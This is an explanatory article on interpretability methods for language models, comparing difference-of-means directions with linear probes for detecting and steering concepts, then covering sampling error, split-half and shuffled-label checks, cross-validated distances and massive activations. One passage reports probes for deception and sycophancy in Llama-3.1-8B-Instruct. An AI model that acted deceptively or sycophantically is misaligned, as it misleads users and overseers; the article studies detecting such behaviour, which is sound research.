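*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the AUC on new texts. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The three ratings are combined into an overall score, which is zero if any of them is zero.

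| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| First principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two methods detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Neither direction steered nearly as well as asking the model for the concept in a prompt. The methods tied on detection partly because the examples were easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. A probe should have a clearer advantage when the class difference is much smaller than the other variation, as in *Fresh in memory*.

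Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap in steering. They added a direction to the activations at the end of statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. With directions built from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. In that larger model, logistic regression did better with three of the five training sets when the aim was to make true statements look false.

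Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes for deception, recognition of high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two probes used differences of means and two used logistic regression, with one of each pair using the last token and the other an average over tokens. The fifth combined logistic regression with a learned weighting of tokens (attention pooling). They steered with all the directions except the two last-token ones and measured how the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the behaviour changed.

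| Behaviour | Best detector on new kinds of data (AUC) | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged (0.722) | Difference of means |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged (0.774) | Difference of means |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression, attention pooling |

The margins in detection were small. For example, the averaged difference of means scored 0.737 for high stakes, and the last-token difference of means scored 0.696 for deception. The reversal for sycophancy may come from how Bajwa and Poesio pooled the tokens. Sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging diluted the difference, while attention pooling could concentrate on the answer. They also did not steer with the last-token difference of means, which was the best detector.

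Both this study and Marks and Tegmark's also added a shorter vector for logistic regression than for the difference of means. They scaled each vector so that adding it would raise the probe's score by as much as moving from one class mean to the other would. The vector's length therefore equals the length of Δ, the difference of means, times the cosine between the probe and Δ. If the cosine is 0.3, the probe's vector is 30% as long as Δ. Wu and colleagues instead tried 14 strengths for each method and kept the best one for each concept, so length is a less likely explanation for their result, though the range of strengths still depended on how large the activations were along each direction.

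A direction can also change the model's answer to a question about a text while changing its behaviour only slightly. On new high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's difference of means raised the readout by 1.34 at twice the normal strength. Another language model's rating of the generated replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale, and the replies became less coherent.

### Why the best detector need not steer best

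A detector's weights depend on the noise as well as on the class difference, which makes them hard to interpret. The same problem arises in decoding brain signals, where *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* warns that an electrode's weight may reflect noise to be filtered out. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* therefore multiplies the weights by the covariance of the signals to recover the pattern associated with each class. Multiplying Fisher's direction $S^{-1}\Delta$ by the covariance $S$ gives back the difference of means $\Delta$.

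In the earlier example with correlated noise, the detector (−0.5, 1) uses the first coordinate only to cancel noise in the second. Adding this vector to an activation lowers the first coordinate, even though the classes do not differ there. Adding Δ = (0, 1) moves the activation by the average difference between real texts of the two classes.

However, Δ does not necessarily steer better. Suppose a later layer computes mood from the second coordinate alone. Adding a unit of Δ then has an effect of 1, while adding a vector of the same length along the detector has an effect of 0.89 and also changes the first coordinate. But if the later layer subtracts half the first coordinate from the second, the detector has the larger effect, 1.12 compared with 1. Which vector works better depends on what later layers respond to, which can't be determined from the means and covariances of the activations.

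*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tries to measure how much adding a vector v to an activation h changes the model's output. If C is the model's final normalisation and output projection, then $C(h+v)\approx C(h)+C(v)$, so the effect of adding v depends on C(v). In each of five models, a score for how well a concept lines up with this projection correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 groups of concepts. By this account, a probe can detect a concept perfectly along a direction that has almost no effect on the output.

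Braun compared 36 datasets of paired examples and found that difference-of-means steering worked better where the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. When those differences point in many directions, a single vector approximates many of them poorly, even if a boundary separates the classes.

The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. Bajwa and Poesio detected high stakes best at layer 20 of 32 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering with the difference of means worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. A late layer may still hold information that the model has already used, in which case changing it there has little effect.

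*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a continuous range of directions between the difference of means and the best probe, comparing them with side effects on the model held equal. The best direction for detection was not the best for steering. Whether an intermediate direction steered better than the difference of means depended on the concept, the layer, the texts and how the vector was applied.

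## How can a recovered class direction be told from noise?

Studies estimate class directions for detection or steering from a limited number of texts, so the estimates contain sampling error. This error is hard to see in a raw class mean because the shared component b is much longer. Centring removes b but not the error, which can be longer than the class-specific part.

### How large is the error?

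Suppose the texts of a class scatter around their mean with length s, and the class-specific part has length d. The average of n texts then contains an error of length about s/√n. If the scatter spreads over many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to the class-specific part. By Pythagoras, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

$$\cos(\hat\delta,\delta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{s^2}{n\,d^2}}}$$

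This ignores error in the reference mean. The same formula holds for the difference between two class means if their class-specific parts are perpendicular and equally long, because the squared error and the squared signal both double.

The centred means of two separate samples of a class share only the true part, so the cosine between them is the square of the cosine between each mean and the true class direction. In the running example, b has length 10, d is 1 and s is 15.

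| Texts per class | Centred mean and true direction | Two centred samples of one class | Two raw samples of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

With 100 texts, the raw class mean looks almost perfectly reproducible, yet 69% of the squared length left after centring is noise.

A noisy direction can still detect the class. If the scatter spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a difference of means with a cosine of 0.55 to the true difference separates new texts with an AUC of 0.99. But it would be a poor choice for steering or for comparison with other concepts, because most of it is noise.

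A direction can't be tested on the texts used to compute it, because each text pulls its own class mean slightly towards itself. If the classes do not differ and the scatter spreads evenly over D dimensions, the sample means, each taken over n texts, still lie about √(2D/n) standard deviations apart along the line between them. For 4,096 dimensions and 100 texts per class, that is nine standard deviations, so the AUC would be 1.000 on those texts and 0.5 on new ones.

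### Agreement between two halves

A split-half check divides the texts of each class at random, builds a direction from each half and takes the cosine r between the two. By the formula above, the direction built from all the texts then has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

with the one that unlimited texts of the same kind would give. In the running example with 100 texts per class, r is only 0.18, which corresponds to 0.55.

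Zeng and colleagues ran this check on their text and image steering vectors, each built from 100 pairs. Nearly all the vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, which corresponds to 0.98 for the full vector. The exceptions were the image vectors for emotion and for left versus right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, whose split-half cosines ranged from 0.45 to 0.84, or about 0.79 to 0.96 for the full vectors. Even the least stable vector was therefore probably more signal than noise.

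Image vectors steered images only about half as well in these two models as in UniAR, and text vectors often steered them better. Noise can explain little of this, because the image vectors for the other six concepts were stable. Noise also doesn't explain why the text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of only 0.09 in Emu3.5. Correcting for noise by dividing the cosine by the accuracies of the two vectors raises it only to about 0.12, even with the lowest split-half value.

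The two halves have to be independent. Subtracting the same reference mean from both puts its error in both. When there is no class-specific part and there are as many reference texts as texts in each half, this raises the expected cosine between the halves from 0 to 0.5. Each half therefore needs its own reference texts, and texts that share a template or a topic belong in the same half.

Braun used a variant of this check to decide how many examples a steering vector needs. For each of 36 datasets, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors built from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs. Most datasets reached a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These values are inflated because the reference includes the pairs in each subset. Even if the data were pure noise, a subset of 100 would have a cosine of √(100/500), or about 0.45, with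 the reference.

However, the overlap matters little when the signal is strong. By the sampling-error formula, a value of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine with the true direction of about 0.93 for 150 pairs and about 0.95 for the 250 pairs Braun used in the main experiments. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to be the main reason many of these vectors steer unreliably.

A split-half cosine of 0.3 is far above what two random directions would give, but random directions are a lenient standard. The cosine between two random directions in UniAR's 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016, and Zeng and colleagues count a text vector and an image vector as aligned when their cosine exceeds twice that. Noise in real activations concentrates in the directions of greatest variance, so two unrelated difference vectors can easily exceed this threshold. The spread among the 500 word vectors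 in Gemma, described earlier, was about 20 times what random directions would give. A stricter test would compare the text vector for one concept with the image vectors for other concepts. The choice of threshold probably does not matter for UniAR's cosines of 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for colour, but it would for values near 0.05.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how large a result the same analysis produces by chance. The researcher pools the texts, assigns the labels at random while keeping the class sizes, and repeats the analysis, for example 999 times. If the real result is the largest of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. Each repetition has to redo every choice that depended on the labels, such as picking the best layer. Otherwise only the real result benefits from those choices.

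In the running example with 100 texts per class, the difference between the sample means has a length of about 2.55. When the labels are shuffled, the length is about 2.12 and nearly always falls between 2.05 and 2.19. A permutation test would therefore almost certainly detect the class difference, even though the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.55 with the true one. Detecting a difference between two sets of texts can take far fewer texts than estimating its direction accurately.

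With paired texts, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs. If whole groups of texts share a label, as when one author wrote all the sad stories in a batch, the shuffle should reassign labels by group. Shuffling the labels of such texts one by one treats the texts as more independent than they are and makes chance results look significant.

### Matched texts and texts from another source

A confound passes both of these checks. If the joyful stories are longer than the sad ones, a direction for length appears in both halves of the data and disappears when the labels are shuffled, just as a direction for mood would.

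Matching removes the confound from the texts. Zeng and colleagues used pairs of texts that differ in one word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For images, they generated a neutral picture and had an editing model change it towards each opposite, with instructions to keep the subject, pose, framing and background. They inspected every pair and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%.

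Matching also reduces sampling error, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels in their difference. If they share 90% of their scatter, 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.90 in the running example, the same as 1,000 unmatched texts per class. This may partly explain why most of Zeng and colleagues' vectors were stable with only 100 pairs.

Matching can't separate a concept from whatever always comes with it. The texts in each pair differ in their last word, and Zeng and colleagues read the activation at that word, so a text vector might represent the word "happy" more than happiness. But the same vector makes generated pictures look happier, which is evidence against this.

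Testing on texts from another source catches confounds that nobody thought to match. Braun kept the training and test questions separate, which rules out a direction that fits only the training questions. But both sets came from the same dataset, with the same behaviour and answer format, so the direction could still depend on the format. Braun also summarises earlier work on the same datasets, in which Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts and found consistently smaller steering effects. They traced part of the unreliability of steering to the models' preference for certain answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training data were balanced.

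If a direction fails to separate the classes in texts from a new source, the result is hard to interpret. The direction may have captured a confound in the original texts, the model may represent the concept differently in the new ones, or the new texts may vary more along the direction. Success is more informative, as long as the two sources do not share the confound. If joyful texts are longer in both sources, a direction for length will still separate the classes in the new one.

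### Random directions when steering

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a change after steering is not evidence that the direction is right. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layers and tokens.

Zeng and colleagues compared a vector built from images taken from above and from below with random directions of the same size. They had UniAR complete the sentence "The shot was taken from" and compared the answers "above" and "below". The model chose "below" 1% of the time at the strongest negative setting, 15% without steering, and 89% at the strongest positive setting. The vector shifted the choice by 4.50 nats (units of natural-log odds), while eight random directions shifted it by −0.17 on average, with a spread of 0.59. The effect is therefore specific to the direction, but it is narrow. In ordinary generation,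 the most likely next word was neither "above" nor "below" at any strength they tried.

Random directions are a weak control because most of them barely involve the features that a model uses. Vectors for other concepts are a stronger control. Zeng and colleagues used both and found that steering towards low image resolution shortened one of the model's descriptions from 65 words to 36. With other vectors of the same size, including random ones, the answers were 57 to 73 words long. A vector built from shuffled labels would also be a good control, since its noise has the same structure as the noise in the real vector.

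Removing directions of equal length, unlike adding them, can change the activations by different amounts, so the ablation study of Qwen2.5 described earlier also matched the size of the changes.

### Which measures predict reliable steering?

Braun tested whether the geometry of the training activations predicts how well a vector steers. For each of 36 datasets, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured success by the change in the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

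Two measures predicted both larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The other is separability, the gap between the two class means along the steering vector divided by the within-class standard deviation. Both correlations were statistically significant.

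Braun also found that vectors for the more steerable datasets converged with fewer pairs, and that the individual differences in these datasets were not much longer than their average. These findings add little independent evidence because both depend, like directional agreement, on the ratio s/d, where s is now the scatter of the pair differences around their average and d is the length of that average. Directional agreement is about $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/d^2}$, and the typical length of a difference divided by d is the reciprocal of that.

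Separability adds information because it depends only on the scatter along the steering vector. Braun computed it on the same activations that produced the vector, which inflates the measure. The inflation along the difference of means was probably modest, since the classes overlapped heavily in the least steerable datasets.

The problem is more serious for two other directions that Braun tried, one from Fisher's discriminant and one from logistic regression. Both were fitted to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction nearly always separates the training examples perfectly. This may explain why even the least steerable datasets showed little or no overlap along these directions, and why separability along Fisher's direction did not correlate significantly with separability along the difference of means. Measuring separability along all three directions on held-out questions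 would show whether it does.

Low directional agreement could come from random scatter, which more texts would average out, or from real differences in how the model represents the behaviour from one question to the next. Braun's results favour real differences. The vectors are already close to what unlimited data of the same kind would give. Better prompts didn't help either. Braun compared seven types of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average, and 29% to 43% of the answers moved the wrong way with every prompt type. These results come from one layer of one older model answering multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well the predictors carry over to free text.

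### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into the problem of a shared component years earlier. Functional MRI records activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and researchers compare the patterns across voxels when a person sees faces or houses, for example. Some voxels respond strongly to everything, which makes all the patterns correlate. Many researchers therefore subtracted each voxel's average over all conditions, usually within each scanning run, before comparing patterns. This is the same as subtracting the grand mean from each class mean.

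Garrido and colleagues objected that the average is a poor estimate of the common pattern because it also contains the signals specific to each condition. They identified two kinds of false conclusion in published work. Some studies took a positive correlation between runs, after subtraction, as evidence that a brain region has a reliable pattern for a particular category. Others took negative correlations as evidence of opposing patterns, but subtraction itself produces negative correlations, just as it produces the cosine of −1/(K − 1) described earlier. Subtraction can also change which pairs of conditions look most alike, especially when one condition varies much more than the others.

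The earlier simulation of faces and houses illustrates the first of these errors, which also affects split-half checks. With two classes, both centred means always have the same split-half cosine. A high cosine for "sad" therefore shows that the sad and joyful texts differ reliably, but the whole difference could come from the joyful texts.

Subtracting the mean does not invalidate the conclusion that two conditions differ, and neuroscientists continued to use subtraction when testing for such differences. *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* subtracts the mean of each run, then tests whether two patterns for the same finger correlate more than patterns for different fingers. Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, found that subtracting each run's mean made classification clearly more accurate, because the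 estimates within a run tend to shift up or down together. Centring each dataset separately could help a probe in the same way, provided every dataset contains the classes in equal proportions.

Subtracting a control condition, the counterpart of neutral text, creates a bias of its own, although it seems to avoid Garrido's objection. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*. They simulated three stimuli whose true patterns had correlations of 0, −0.2 and 0.8, with five noisy trials each, then added a strong common pattern. The table gives the expected correlations at their highest noise level, calculated from the simulation's settings and assuming five trials for the control condition too.

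| Pair of stimuli | True | With noise | With noise and common pattern | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.2 | −0.07 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Noise alone pulls the correlations towards zero. Subtracting the control removes the common pattern but also subtracts the control's noise from every stimulus, so the results all share that noise.

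Emotion vectors that share a small neutral set have the same problem. Suppose each emotion in the running example has 1,000 texts but the neutral mean comes from only 50. The error in the neutral mean has a squared length of 225/50 = 4.5, and every emotion vector contains it. Two emotion vectors with perpendicular class-specific parts would then have a cosine of 0.79. A reference set should therefore be at least as large as each class, and preferably much larger.

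As a remedy, Diedrichsen and colleagues proposed a statistical model that never subtracts a pattern. It treats the common pattern, the condition-specific patterns and the noise as separate sources of variance, and estimates the size of each and the correlations between the specific patterns. In the simulation, it recovered the true correlations at every noise level. Without a control condition, however, the model can't distinguish a strong common pattern from specific patterns that are all positively correlated, so the researcher has to assume that at least one pair of conditions is unrelated. The same problem arises in language models, because emotional language in general could count either as part of b or as something the emotions share.

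### Distances that average zero when nothing differs

Neuroscientists also turned from correlations to distances, which do not depend on the choice of baseline. Partly for this reason, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, prefer Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances (a Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance measured after whitening).

Ordinary distances are biased upward because squaring makes every error positive. The expected squared distance between two sample means is the true squared distance plus 2s²/n. With 100 texts per class in the running example, the expected value is 6.5 when the true squared distance is 2, and 4.5 when the classes are identical.

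*Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that this bias can create false structure when some conditions have noisier estimates than others. With language-model activations, small classes would look like outliers. If the true squared distance between two classes is 2, the expected estimate is 2.45 when both classes have 1,000 texts, but 13.5 when one has only 20.

A cross-validated distance removes the bias by multiplying two independent estimates of the difference instead of squaring one. Let $\hat\Delta_A$ and $\hat\Delta_B$ be the differences of means from two separate halves of the texts, with errors $e_A$ and $e_B$. Then

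$$\hat\Delta_A\cdot\hat\Delta_B=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\Delta\cdot e_B+e_A\cdot\Delta+e_A\cdot e_B$$

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms also average zero. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true squared distance, which is zero when the classes do not differ. Single estimates can be negative, and replacing those with zero would bring the bias back. Guggenmos et al. (2018), who worked with magnetic recordings of brain activity, recommend the cross-validated Euclidean distance as the default for comparing patterns.

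Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, also derived how much the estimates vary. If the scatter in the running example spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions and the 100 texts per class are split into halves, the estimate has an expected value of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.17. For identical classes, the expected value is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Dividing the texts into ten parts, and multiplying the difference from each part by the average difference from the other nine, lowers the standard deviation for identical classes to 0.10.

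When the texts are split into halves and the same scatter spreads over only ten dimensions, the standard deviation for identical classes rises from 0.14 to 2.8, so a true value of 2 can't be distinguished from noise. Whitening helps when part of the class difference lies outside the noisy directions, but it requires an estimate of the covariance. For brain data, the 2016 paper suggests shrinking that estimate by about 40% towards one that contains only the variances of individual voxels.

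Like split-half agreement, the method depends on independent halves. If the same 100 topics appear in both, an accidental difference between the sad and joyful stories on a topic also appears in both and counts as a real distance. Assigning each topic to only one half prevents this.

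## Does the shared component do useful work in the model?

Subtracting a mean from stored activations can't affect the model, because the run that produced them is over. Removing the same vector while the model runs changes the input to every later layer. If this damages the model's performance, that isn't a reason to avoid subtracting the mean from stored activations. Nor does a clear map of centred class means show that the model could work without the subtracted mean.

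A constant vector contains no information about the text, but later layers can still depend on it. One reason is normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward step, many current models rescale the activation h, which has d coordinates, to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A long shared component therefore makes the rest of the activation shorter after normalisation. In the running example, one text's activation has a length of 18.1, from b (10), the class-specific part (1) and scatter (15). Removing b reduces the length to 15.0, so the other parts are 20% longer after normalisation. At a token where one coordinate is 1,000 and the rest have a combined length of 10, zeroing the large coordinate makes the rest 100 times as long after normalisation, and the later layers' weights were never trained on inputs like that.

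The damage also depends on what replaces the component. Zeroing removes everything along a direction u, while mean replacement sets the amount to its average $\bar a$ over many texts:

$$h' = h-(u\cdot h)\,u+\bar a\,u$$

If the component averages 10 across texts and is 10.3 for one text, zeroing it moves that text's activation by 10.3, while replacing it with the mean moves the activation by 0.3. Zeroing therefore tests whether the model depends on the component at all, and mean replacement tests whether it depends on how the component varies from text to text.

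### Altering massive activations in trained models

For massive activations, the two tests usually have opposite results. Owen and colleagues found that models predicted almost equally well when these values were replaced with their averages from other texts, but setting them to zero ruined some models. We would expect this if the values act as a constant that later layers rely on.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, zeroed the massive values either in the output of the feed-forward network that creates them or in the input to that network's final weights. They measured the damage as perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better).

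| Massive values zeroed | Qwen2.5-7B, WikiText | Qwen2.5-7B, C4 | LLaMA3.2-3B, C4 | GPT-2, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.5 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| One step before the output | 6.6 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| In the output | 71,836 | 67,518 | 21,951 | 14.9 |

Zeroing the output destroyed the performance of the Qwen and LLaMA models but barely affected GPT-2. Zeroing the massive activations one step earlier probably left some large values in place. Raman and colleagues conclude from the middle row that most massive activations are safe to remove, because they believe the earlier intervention also stops them from appearing in later layers. If it did, both interventions would leave similar activations for the later layers, and the perplexities should not differ ten-thousandfold.

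Replacing the massive values in the output with a mean was as destructive as zeroing them. This doesn't contradict Owen and colleagues, because the mean here covers all the values in the same array. Nearly all of them are tiny, so the mean is close to zero.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares zeroing the largest activation values with zeroing the same number of random ones. In Pythia-160m, zeroing the top six values lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random values lowered it to 40.6%. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random values barely changed it, to 63.7%. Random values are a weak control, because zeroing an ordinary value changes the activation far less than zeroing a massive one.

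Their explanation is that large values protect the model from small disturbances. A simple neuron with weights w and intercept a switches on where w·x + a passes zero, and an activation x lies at a distance of

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+a|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

from that boundary. With w = (0.6, −0.8) and a = 0, the activation (1, 1) is 0.2 from the boundary and a slight change can flip the neuron. The activation (100, 1) is 59.2 away. In the Shakespeare model, zeroing the top four values nearly quadrupled the number of boundaries close to the data. The share of predictions that stayed the same under a small adversarial change to the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Part of that fall may simply reflect a model that no longer works properly.

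Removing part of the shared component can be harmless. Shi and colleagues zeroed some coordinates of the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, in every layer after the massive activation appears. They started with the coordinates that normalisation weights most heavily. Zeroing 10% of them raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, and zeroing 70% left it at 64.6. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9, but fine-tuning the model with all of them zeroed brought it to 62.2, so further training could recover most of the loss.

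None of this limits what researchers can do to stored class means. In experiments on a running model, replacing the component with its mean is a better default than setting it to zero, because zeroing mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar input.

### A separate channel for the answer

A trained model's dependence on massive activations doesn't show that models need them. They might be a workaround for a problem in the architecture. Layers use the residual stream for intermediate computation, and the model also computes its final prediction from it, so a model may need a stable component in the stream that later layers won't disturb.

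*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested this idea by training small models with two channels. Layers can write to and erase from a working channel. They can also add its contents to an answer channel but can't overwrite what is already there. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from the answer channel alone. If massive activations came from the double role of the residual stream, the answer channel should have been free of them.

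The table describes the channel from which each 290-million-parameter model makes its predictions. The outlier ratio is the average size of the largest coordinate divided by the average size of the median coordinate. Concentration is the main outlier's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Model | Outlier ratio | Concentration on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
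| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two channels | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two channels, six times the penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The answer channel contained an outlier, smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. Heavier penalties on additions to the channel increased this concentration. All four models had similar perplexity. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer, which would suggest the outlier has a function.

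The answer channel may simply have inherited the outlier from the working channel because nothing in training pushed the model to filter it out. The map from the working channel to the answer channel starts out as an exact copy, and the outlier sits in coordinate 22 of both. The standard model is also an odd reference point, since a concentration of 1.01 means that its outlier was about the same size at the first token as elsewhere. The model with normalised queries and keys did equally well with almost no outlier at the first token.

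Vemula trained one model per configuration. The 290-million-parameter models also had a higher perplexity than the 160-million-parameter ones (about 56 compared with 41), so they were probably undertrained. The experiment shows that a separate answer channel is not enough to remove the outlier, but it is weak evidence that models need one.

### Training models that have less of it

The best evidence that massive activations are largely a by-product comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, and changed one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are. These are attention components that put most of their weight on a particular token, such as the first, regardless of the text.

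| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise the output of each block as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalise block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a tanh function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
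| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Among models with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1, the largest activation ranged from 92 to 42,365, so the size of massive activations hardly matters for prediction. Several models also had attention sinks without massive activations, so a model doesn't need massive activations to direct attention to the first token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise found a strong sink in a model whose activations had much smaller norms.

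The gate multiplies each attention output by a number that depends on the current activation, so the model can reduce that output directly. With the gate, both the sinks and the massive activations nearly disappeared. A gate that used the same value for every activation did not have this effect. This supports the view that the model learns sinks as a substitute for such a gate, which the standard architecture lacks.

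Changing the optimiser can also help prevent extreme outliers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained on a trillion tokens without developing them. Its developers used the optimiser Muon, which, unlike Adam, avoids favouring individual coordinates, but they needed other changes as well.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, agree that models can do without the outliers but argue that something has to take over their function. They trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped the activations during training. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. Adding gates to attention lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800 and the loss to 1.957. A second set of gates, placed after normalisation, lowered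 the largest activation to 430 and the loss to 1.951. With the attention gates in place, training converged even with a cap of 10, at a loss of 1.960. In a model with 24 billion parameters, the second set of gates raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

They argue that outliers serve to rescale activations. An outlier makes an activation longer, so normalisation shrinks all the activation's other coordinates. The outlier itself has little direct effect because the model scales it down afterwards. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token, but the learned weight that multiplies it after normalisation was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most coordinates. This scaling down also weakens Fahradyan and colleagues' argument, because their proof assumes that neurons give the large coordinate substantial weight.

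The two training studies got different results with the tanh function. Sun and colleagues found it as good as normalisation, but Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by about 0.25, which would turn a perplexity of 10 into nearly 13. The learning rate may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues trained at 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for their standard model, and their plain tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Normalisation, and perhaps the outliers that work through it, may mainly keep training stable at high learning rates.

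The evidence that the shared component has a function is therefore compatible with the evidence that it is a by-product. A standard model comes to depend on its massive activations during training, but a model with another way to rescale or switch off its components can reach the same quality with much smaller activations.

### Large coordinates at ordinary tokens

Coordinate 304 matters more for class means than massive activations do. Averaging from the 50th token onward excludes the extreme values at the first token, but a coordinate that is large at every token stays in every class mean. Qiu and colleagues call such coordinates residual sinks.

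Residual sinks appeared in all four of the released models examined, including two without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, no activation exceeded 38.5, but coordinate 1572 was larger than all others throughout the text. GPT-OSS, which has built-in parameters that serve as attention sinks, showed the same pattern. A model without massive activations can therefore still have a shared component, and its class means need centring. Subtracting a mean removes a residual sink to the extent that the sink's value is constant.

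However, some large coordinates vary between inputs. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff reported in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) that a single high-variance coordinate in a fine-tuned model could be enough to perform a classification task with little loss of accuracy. Zeroing such a coordinate in stored activations could remove the class difference, so it is worth first checking whether the centred class means differ along it by more than sampling error.

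### Do more uniform activations help?

If anisotropy were simply a defect, reducing it during training should improve models. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* provides a direct comparison, because its modified training objective lowered the average cosine between activations from 0.51 to as little as 0.31. The table compares the standard model with the most uniform one.

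| Test | Standard | Most uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine × 100 | 51.3 | 31.0 |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| Question answering as inference (QNLI) | 79.7 | 79.1 |

Two scores rose and three fell, all by less than two points. The changed objective may also have affected these scores in ways unrelated to anisotropy, but the large drop in the average cosine didn't bring a large gain.

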